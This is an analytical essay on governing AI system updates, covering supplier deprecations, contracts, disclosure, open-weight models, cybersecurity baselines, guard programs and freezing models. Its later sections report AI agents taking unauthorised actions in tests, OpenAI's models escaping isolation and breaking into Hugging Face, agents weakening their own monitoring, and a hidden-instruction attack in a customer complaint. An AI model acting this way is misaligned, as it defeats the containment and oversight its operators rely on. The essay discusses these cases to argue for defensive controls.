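Pinning a model version helps only until the supplier retires it. According to *Model deprecations*, Anthropic gives customers at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model, posting the date and emailing those who use the model. After that date, requests fail. Anthropic has deprecated most models about a year after release, so a customer can expect about one forced model change a year.

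OpenAI puts each model in one of three states. An active model has no retirement date, a deprecated one still works but has a date, and a shut-down one no longer accepts standard requests. OpenAI notifies affected customers by email and in its documentation. The length of notice varies. In an email reproduced in *Deprecation notice*, a thread on its developer forum, OpenAI told developers that it would shut down a batch of older models over the next three to six months, starting on 23 July 2026. For some older image models, OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists a notice date of 2 June 2026 and a removal date of 1 December. OpenAI's documentation has recommended different replacements for one of these models, so a customer who tests one early may have to test another.

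Model names can mislead too. In *Clarification needed*, a developer asked whether it was safe to move from the dated version of GPT-5 mini, which shuts down on 11 December 2026, to the short name "gpt-5-mini". Another user replied that the short name only points to the dated version. A short name can also be risky because a supplier can point it at a different model.

When a provider retires a model, customers also lose the work they put into fine-tuning it. A user in the *Deprecation notice* thread observed that fine-tuned versions would shut down too, including those of GPT-4.1 nano, which customers could still fine-tune even though it had three months left before shutdown.

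Sixty days is tight for the ticket company, because it has to repeat its fine-tuning on the new model. Suppose it needs two weeks to train and test the new version and revise its change plan, one week for a shadow run and 30 days for a staged release. That takes 51 days and leaves nine to repeat any step that goes wrong. Once the old model retires, the shift leader has nothing to roll back to. A failed request is still better than a silent swap, because the support workers notice the missing summary and read the ticket.

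Companies that reach a model through an intermediary may have less time before it is removed than those that use the developer's own service. Snowflake's *Cortex model deprecations for May 2026* set 1 May as the removal date for Claude Opus 4. According to Make's *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026*, Anthropic's own service was to keep the model six weeks longer. DigitalOcean, which hosts other companies' models, gives 14 days' notice. It calls a model "deprecated" when customers can no longer reach it, whereas OpenAI uses the word for models that still work. Contracts should therefore state the date when requests will begin to fail.

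### Contracts and component records

Schnurr distinguishes information that a supplier sends unprompted from information that a customer has to request. Updates belong in the unprompted category, because a customer can't ask about a change it doesn't know of. Requests suit an investigation, when the customer knows what it needs. The ticket company's contract could cover both:

- The supplier gives notice of any change behind a fixed version name, including changes to hidden prompts and compression.
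- It lets the company try a new model before the old one retires, and runs both for at least 90 days.
- It keeps the two most recent fine-tuned versions.
- It answers questions about a suspected fault within two working days and hands over the relevant logs.

A large supplier may refuse to negotiate with a small customer. The customer can still compare published policies and choose a supplier whose notice period it can accept, as part of the due diligence ETSI requires it to carry out on outside providers.

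Schnurr suggests that the more a component shapes a system's risks, the more information its user can reasonably demand. The ticket company would have a strong claim to information about its supplier's model, but a weak one to information about the maker of a spelling checker. A supplier with trade secrets could show sensitive material to a regulator or a trusted third party. Schnurr also prefers information to pass through existing contracts, so a company that buys through a cloud host would ask the host, which would ask the model's maker. This is practical because the company may not know who the maker is. But each link can delay a notice, and Article 25 doesn't make clear what the maker owes the host.

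The company also needs its own record of what was running on a given day. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) describes an AI bill of materials, which adds the origin of the data and the training settings to the usual list of software components. For the assistant's March version, this bill would list the supplier's model, the fine-tuned weights, the training tickets, the prompt and a copy of the retrieval store. When a bad summary appears, the developers can swap in the February entries one at a time and see which one removes the fault.

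The entry for the supplier's model will be the weakest because the company can record only a version name. ETSI requires developers to publish hashes only for components they make available to others, and a supplier that sells access over the internet does not release its weights.

### Retraining decisions in US defence purchasing

Lugo and Davis also show what happens when a purchasing process doesn't assign the decision to retrain. They took two invented programmes through the planning phase of the Software Acquisition Pathway, the main route by which the US Department of Defense buys software. One was an AI system that combines images, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets to a human operator. The other was conventional software that calculates fuel-efficient flight plans.

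They judged whether the department's guidance gave explicit, partial or no support on five concerns. They found it generally sufficient for the flight planner. For the targeting system, it gave explicit support only for testing, and partial support for data rights, cybersecurity and traceability, human oversight, and management after delivery.

The guidance on managing the system after delivery covers monitoring and updates, but it doesn't specify how much drift calls for retraining or when a retrained model needs a new authorisation. A programme office could therefore treat a major change to the model as an ordinary software update, and the official who accepted the original risk might never see the new version. Lugo and Davis add that an office without its own expertise is more likely to adopt whatever approach the contractor proposes. The contractor would then help decide when its own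 product needs another review.

A 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, M-25-22, supports useful contract terms on agency-controlled test data, independent evaluation, rollback and performance standards that new versions must meet before release. But it is a supplementary document, and the office buying the system has to know to look for it. Lugo and Davis would require each programme's support plan to define what triggers monitoring, retraining, rollback and a new authorisation.

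One person made all the judgements, and both programmes were invented, so this is evidence of a gap in the documents, not of mistakes in any real programme. The ticket company's plan has a similar gap. It limits fine-tuning to once a month but gives nobody the job of deciding whether each month's fine-tuning is needed. The head of support could decide this each month after reading the test lead's figures on drift.

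### Telling users about material changes

Support workers learn from experience when to trust the assistant. They may know that it always reports injuries but sometimes muddles order numbers. After an update, this may no longer be true. Ferrario and Hatherley use the term "update opacity" for cases where users can't say why the current version gives a different output from the previous one for the same input. With a language model, users may not even notice the update, because the wording of the summaries varies anyway.

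Update opacity has several causes. Perhaps nobody recorded the change, or users can't open the system that holds the record. Even a record they can open may be too technical for someone who has two minutes for each ticket.

Announcing every change would make matters worse, because staff would soon stop reading the notices. In a year the company might fine-tune the model 12 times, edit the prompt 20 times, release new code 17 times and change the retrieval store on 250 days. That would produce about 300 notices, or more than one per working day. Ferrario and Hatherley's disclosure threshold is meant to limit notices to material changes, those large enough to affect how far users should rely on the system. The notice should appear where people work and give the practical consequence, for example: "Since Tuesday the assistant rates fewer battery complaints as urgent. Read these tickets in full."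 Managers get a longer summary, and auditors get the complete record.

In Ferrario and Hatherley's stroke example, a junior doctor follows the system's advice four days after an update, and the patient deteriorates. The provider can show that it stayed within the approved limits, and the hospital can show that it trained its staff at launch, but neither can show that the doctor knew the advice for elderly patients had changed. Under the proposal, the provider announces the change and the hospital acknowledges the notice. If the provider judges a change too small to announce, it records that judgement and is responsible for it.

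The proposal's weak point is that the provider chooses the threshold and may prefer not to advertise changes. OpenAI, for example, released its sycophantic GPT-4o update without announcing it. The ticket company can avoid much of this problem by keeping a full log that any employee can open and sending notices only for material changes. A worker who finds a summary strange can then look up what changed that week.

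ETSI requires notice to end-users before every model update, however small, but not before a prompt edit or a change to the retrieval store. The company would have to announce a monthly fine-tuning that altered almost nothing, but not a prompt edit that made the assistant stop mentioning refunds. To meet the standard and keep its staff reading the notices, it could list routine fine-tuning dates on a calendar and show notices on the ticket screen only for changes that matter.

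### Open-weight models

Some makers publish a model's weights for anyone to download. A company that runs such an open-weight model on its own servers holds the file, so nobody can swap or retire the model without the company's knowledge. The company can compute a hash of the file, keep every old version and roll back years later.

An operator that downloads an open-source model loses the supplier who would have warned it about problems. If researchers find a backdoor in the model, the maker may publish a corrected version, but the maker has no list of the people who downloaded the old one. ETSI accepts that some of the developers' duties are less applicable to open-source models. An operator that uses a poorly documented model must justify the choice in writing, assess the risks, add safeguards and share the document with its end-users.

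The AI Act exempts free and open-source suppliers from the written agreement with the provider of a high-risk system, unless they supply a general-purpose model. The maker of an open-weight language model therefore seems to owe an agreement even to companies it doesn't know. Schnurr would apply the duty only where the two have a direct contract about the system, which a download alone probably would not create. On that reading, the company building the high-risk system would have to produce all the evidence about the model on its own.

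Without a supplier's emails, the ticket company would need to make somebody responsible for finding out about security problems and corrected versions. The security manager could check the maker's release page and the security press every week, and the test lead could decide whether a corrected version justified a new round of fine-tuning.

Many companies rent open-weight models from a host, so they face some of the same problems as customers of closed models. The host can compress the model without telling anyone, or withdraw it at short notice. Snowflake set 1 May 2026 as the removal date for both Claude Opus 4 and two of OpenAI's open-weight models. But a company that has kept a copy of the weights and of its own fine-tuning can move both to another host, whereas a customer of a closed model has to start again with a different model.

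## Whether minimum requirements are the right tool

Test sets, named owners and notice periods all cost money, and anyone who requires them in a baseline assumes that organisations that meet it suffer less harm. Researchers have tried to check this assumption for ordinary software, and the best-studied case is Cyber Essentials, a British certification scheme that began in 2014.

### Evidence from Cyber Essentials

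Cyber Essentials has five controls: firewalls, secure configuration, limits on user accounts, protection against malicious software, and prompt security updates. An organisation assesses itself, an outside body reviews the answers, and the certificate lasts a year. A higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, adds independent testing. The scheme is meant to stop common attacks that need little skill, not targeted ones.

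Such, Ciholas and colleagues tested the five controls on paper in *Basic Cyber Hygiene*. They drew 200 vulnerabilities at random from the 10,488 recorded in a public database over two years, and studied the networks of four small firms: a finance company, a specialist scientific service, a web developer and a hotel business. Two researchers independently judged whether each vulnerability applied to a firm and whether the controls would mitigate it. Of the 137 that applied to at least one firm, the controls fully mitigated 95 (69 per cent), partly mitigated 40 and did not mitigate two. Security updates contributed the most. In 38 of the 40 partial cases, the firm was safe only once a vendor had released a fix.

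These results depend on the assumption that firms apply the controls almost perfectly, and nobody tested them by attacking the networks. The researchers also left out phishing, malicious employees and targeted attacks. The UK government sometimes overstates the findings. DSIT's *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024) describes the study as covering 20 firms, but 16 of those only answered a survey. It also cites a figure of 99 per cent from an earlier report on the same research. That figure probably combines fully and partly mitigated vulnerabilities, which together make up 135 out of 137, or 98.5 per cent.

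For its evaluation, DSIT had consultants survey 606 organisations that held or had once held a certificate, and 516 that never had. In the first group, 82 per cent were confident that the controls had improved their protection. But the organisations without certificates were about as confident in their own security, so confidence is poor evidence that the scheme works. The survey did not use a random sample of certificate holders, and the consultants could not match the two groups in detail. They also did not measure attacks, which are rare for any one organisation and which victims may not disclose.

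Insurance claims are better evidence because they record actual losses. In 2022 data cited by DSIT, organisations with Cyber Essentials made 80 per cent fewer claims than others with the same policy. In the speech *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, a UK minister gave a figure of 92 per cent and said the government could now prove that the scheme improves security.

That goes too far, because careful firms may be more likely to seek a certificate. Suppose that the certificate has no effect, that 1 per cent of careful firms make a claim each year and that 8 per cent of careless ones do. Suppose also that 90 per cent of certified firms are careful, compared with 10 per cent of the rest:

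- certified firms: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 8 = 1.7 per cent make a claim
- other firms: 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 8 = 7.3 per cent make a claim

The certified firms would make 77 per cent fewer claims entirely because of selection. Selection that strong is unlikely, though, and even perfect sorting couldn't produce a gap of 92 per cent at these rates. The certificate probably does some good, but the claims data don't show how much.

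Another bias works in the opposite direction. The UK government's *Cyber security longitudinal survey* (2026), which interviews the same organisations repeatedly, found that those hurt by an incident were more likely to improve their adherence to the five controls afterwards. A simple comparison would therefore count some past victims as well protected.

Comparable evidence for an AI baseline probably doesn't exist yet. ETSI's and China's standards have been in place for only about a year, and NIST hasn't finished its overlays. An insurer would need at least a year of claims from organisations that follow a baseline and from similar ones that don't. A paper study like Such and colleagues' would be faster. Researchers could randomly sample recorded AI failures and judge which ones ETSI's binding provisions would have prevented. The share would probably be well below 69 per cent for failures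 such as a summary that omits a kettle fire. Updates helped most in the Cyber Essentials study, but an update that corrects one omission in a model may cause another.

### Neglected basics

Some people think AI companies mainly need to do what security engineers have recommended for decades. Their best evidence comes from tests that went wrong. Between July and October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed about 30 cases of AI agents taking unauthorised actions during training or testing, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*. In the best-known case, OpenAI's models escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

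Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, McKinney and Python (2026) argue in *EFF's AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework* that the companies failed to take basic precautions when they tested powerful models on systems connected to the internet. They say ordinary security measures would probably have prevented the breaches. Because monitoring was poor, developers discovered most of the incidents long afterwards. In September, Hoffman-Andrews, Noble and Daly (2026), in *EFF to Lawmakers*, had named better monitoring and stronger sandboxing (running a program in a closed environment) as two of the missing measures. They want any new legislation to close gaps in existing law.

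Government security agencies give similar advice. Under the slogan "secure by design", the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its foreign partners have urged software makers to take responsibility for security instead of leaving it to customers, and CISA has said that this applies to AI too. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, recommended removing unnecessary access, patching faster, dealing with unsupported systems, restricting privileges and rehearsing incident response, according to Happy Mag's *Five Eyes warns AI-powered cyber attacks could be just months away*. None of these steps is specific to AI. iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* reports that Australia's government told its agencies they could stay protected without the most advanced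 models if they fixed long-neglected fundamentals.

This position depends on the claim that ordinary lapses caused the incidents. Some cases fit that claim well. According to a TechRadar article by an executive at the security firm Mitiga, Anthropic's test machines were connected to the live internet because of a misunderstanding with its evaluation partner, while the models had been told they were offline. Simple procedures, such as a checklist and a call to the partner, can fix this kind of problem.

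The OpenAI case fits less well. OpenAI says in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that it had controls to isolate the models and that the models circumvented them. Ordinary practice may not be enough to contain a program that looks for a way out. OpenAI would prefer this explanation to one that blames its carelessness. EFF can also reply that it asked for stronger sandboxing, and that engineers have long built systems to withstand intruders who probe for weaknesses. OpenAI itself lists insecure software and weak access controls among problems that have persisted for decades. EFF probably has the better argument on break-ins.

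But its argument covers only part of what can go wrong after an update. Suppose the ticket assistant stops mentioning burnt hands after the March fine-tuning. Nobody has broken in, every server has the latest patches and the access logs look normal. Regression testing is an ordinary practice too, and it could detect the fault. However, ordinary practice also lets a developer concentrate on the functions a change affects, and nobody can identify those reliably in a retrained model.

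### Extra requirements for AI

Another group would keep the existing baselines and add requirements for AI. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposes in *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* that NIST or an industry body should write a detailed catalogue of controls for developers of the most capable models, and that each phase of development should have set risk management activities.

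The case for additions rests on the idea that an AI system can cause an incident without any attacker, which a baseline that deals only with outside attackers doesn't cover. In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA officially distinguished "control incidents" from cybersecurity incidents in a list of ten voluntary practices. *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, in National Law Review, explains that a computer system or its information is the target of a cybersecurity incident, whereas the AI system is the source of a control incident. In a control incident, the system takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that break its operator's rules or safeguards.

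However, the definition has a gap, which the Mitiga executive calls a blind spot. If an attacker hides an instruction in a complaint and the ticket assistant obeys it, the agencies count the action as instructed, so it isn't a control incident. The gap does little harm if the organisation handles the case as an ordinary cyberattack, but a company that followed only the new list could miss it.

Some additions would be much stricter. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, would have government agencies define hazard levels for AI, with required safeguards for each level and independent examiners inside the companies. The proposal is modeled on how the US already classifies nuclear facilities and laboratories that handle dangerous germs.

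The main worry about additions is cost, especially for small firms. If the ticket company has people read 500 test summaries a month at two minutes each, that takes about 200 hours a year, or €8,000 at €40 an hour. A shop with 200 tickets a month would need just as many for the same confidence, because the size of the test depends on the error rate it has to detect, not on the size of the business. Even ordinary security requirements can be expensive. In the survey for the UK government's *Insuring Resilience* (2025), 65 per cent of small and medium-sized firms reported having to meet specific security requirements for cyber insurance, and half of those spent between £5,000 and £25,000 to comply. Only 104 of the 9,000 firms sent the survey replied, so these figures are rough.

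Cyber Essentials is cheap by comparison, yet few of the smallest firms have it. According to CyberSmart's *Cyber Essentials Statistics* (2026), the number of certificates issued to large employers in the year to June 2026 was about 52 per cent of the number of such employers. For firms with fewer than ten staff, the figure was 1.4 per cent.

Critics also say that long lists of requirements turn security into paperwork. DSIT's survey offers some support for this. The most common main reason for first getting a certificate, given by 35 per cent of users, was that government contracts required it. ISO 27001 is a much more demanding international standard for managing information security, but of 53 organisations that held it without Cyber Essentials, 42 per cent said they met only some of the five basic controls. The sample is small and the answers are self-reported, but they suggest that an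 organisation can pass an elaborate audit of its procedures and still lack basic protection.

The usual reply is that requirements can be few and concrete, and can fall on whoever is best able to meet them. A supplier with thousands of customers can afford to test its model thoroughly, and hazard levels would limit the strictest rules to the most dangerous systems. This would only partly help the ticket company, which would still have to test its own fine-tuned version. A small firm that can't afford those tests might do better to use the supplier's model without fine-tuning it.

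### Rules about outcomes

Both positions rely on lists of safeguards, which go out of date. The operators of Cyber Essentials review its controls every year, which is quick for a standard, but the Five Eyes warned that "cyber risk assumptions can become outdated in months, not years". One alternative is to specify the result and leave the method open. Help Net Security's *Be a good AI ancestor* (2026), by Lisa Thee of the Global Council for Responsible AI, proposes that the industry define red lines, test them and prove compliance.

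The law already has a flexible rule, "reasonable security", which requires a company to take precautions that suit the threats it faces. National Law Review's *Technological Shifts Compel New Executive Orders for AI and Quantum Computing* argues that recent AI incidents are changing what counts as reasonable. The rule can therefore require more as the threat grows without anyone redrafting it. But a company may not learn exactly what the rule required until a court or regulator decides after a breach.

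A red line is clearer. The ticket company could ban summaries that reveal another customer's address, and the rule would apply equally to the February model, the March model and any later model. But somebody has to be able to measure whether the company obeys it. To be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one summary in 100,000 breaks the rule, the company would need to check about 300,000 summaries and find no leaks. At 10,000 summaries a month, that would take two and a half years, during which the model would change about thirty times.

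Supporters can answer that a company that has to pay for every leak has a reason to look for causes that no checklist mentions. That is true of a company with money to lose, but a small firm might go bankrupt, and compensation doesn't help a customer whose violent former partner has learned their address. A red line works much better when a program can enforce it on every output.

### Limits outside the model

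Suppose that M is the model, x is a ticket, and G is an ordinary program that stands between the model and everyone else. The support worker sees:

output = G(M(x))

If G keeps its output within a limit for every text it could receive, the limit holds for any model M. The company's old tests of G remain valid when the model changes, as with the filter for addresses and telephone numbers. The ordinary argument about software changes applies again because G is code that somebody can read.

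The ticket company could use several such limits:

| Limit | What it ensures after any update | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The program gives the model only the current customer's records | The model can't copy an address from another customer's file | Addresses that the model memorised during fine-tuning |
| The assistant can write only to the ticket screen | It can't email customer data to an attacker | A support worker who copies a false summary into an email |
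| A keyword search marks every ticket that contains words such as "fire", "smoke" or "burn" | The warning appears even if the summary omits the danger | "The handle started to glow" |
| If the company ever allows refunds, at most €50 each and 20 a day | Losses can't exceed €1,000 a day | A fraudster who collects €1,000 every day |

The October guidance from the three US agencies includes similar measures. Organisations should give an AI agent only the access its task needs, let it contact only approved network addresses through a monitored gateway, and be able to stop it quickly. The Mitiga executive would add short-lived credentials for each agent that the operator can revoke, and logs that the agent can't alter, because agents have weakened their own monitoring before. Mitiga sells security services, but the advice about logs is sound.

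These limits are good at preventing harmful actions but not at ensuring useful ones. No filter can make the model write a complete summary. The keyword search helps only because it bypasses the model, and the company wouldn't need the assistant if ordinary code could do the whole job. Limits also become looser as a system becomes more useful. An agent that books repairs, orders parts and issues refunds needs permission to do all three, and it can misuse each permission. The company can cap amounts and require human approval for large ones, which reduces the possible damage but doesn't improve the agent's decisions.

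The claim that a limit holds for any model also assumes that the program enforcing it has no flaw that a model can exploit. The US agencies tell organisations to expect that agents "will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities", and OpenAI's models did get past their isolation. A sandbox that held last year's model may therefore not hold this year's, even if its code is the same. This is a minor concern for an assistant that can only return text to a small program, but a company that lets an agent run code it has written should test the sandbox again whenever it adopts a more capable model.

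### Forbidding updates

The company could also freeze the system by pinning the supplier's model, stopping fine-tuning, and locking the prompt and the retrieval store. Existing test results would then stay valid as long as customers kept writing the same kinds of tickets. This is tempting for a small firm that can afford one thorough assessment but not twelve a year.

The drawback is a growing number of unpatched flaws. Matthew Guariglia, an EFF policy analyst, told a US congressional subcommittee that a long delay between the release of a fix and its installation is "disastrous" because it gives attackers time to exploit the flaw (*Statement of Matthew Guariglia, Ph.D*, 2026). He expects the danger to grow as AI makes flaws cheaper to find. *Fears of an AI cyber apocalypse are a bit premature*, a Bloomberg Opinion editorial, reports that Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave selected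 companies a specialised model for finding flaws, turned up more than 129,000 verified flaws between April and July 2026. It also cites a Google report that hackers had exploited only about 0.2 per cent of the vulnerabilities found. That low rate suggests any single flaw is unlikely to be exploited, but it is less reassuring for a system that never receives a fix, because its flaws accumulate.

Rapid patching can also disrupt services. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, a rapid succession of security patches caused outages at banks and the National Security Agency, according to the Cato Institute's *Why We Shouldn’t Rush to Blame AI for All Those Recent Outages*. Many companies patch slowly anyway. Bloomberg Opinion cites a study in which firms fully fixed only 26 per cent of the vulnerabilities that attackers were known to be exploiting, and reports that many organisations still normally take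 30 to 60 days to fix critical flaws.

A company doesn't have to freeze everything, though. Most patches fix the software around the model, such as the web server, database and ticket system, without changing the weights. The ticket company could install those patches within days and change the model only once a quarter, after a full test. It should still run a short test of the summaries after patching any software that prepares tickets for the model, since the patch can alter what the model receives.

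Freezing the model becomes a worse choice the longer it lasts. Researchers keep publishing new ways to hide instructions in a complaint, and a frozen model gains no resistance to them. Customers also start asking about new topics, such as scooters. Once the supplier retires the version, the company has to make all the postponed changes at once, with staff who haven't tested an update since the freeze began.
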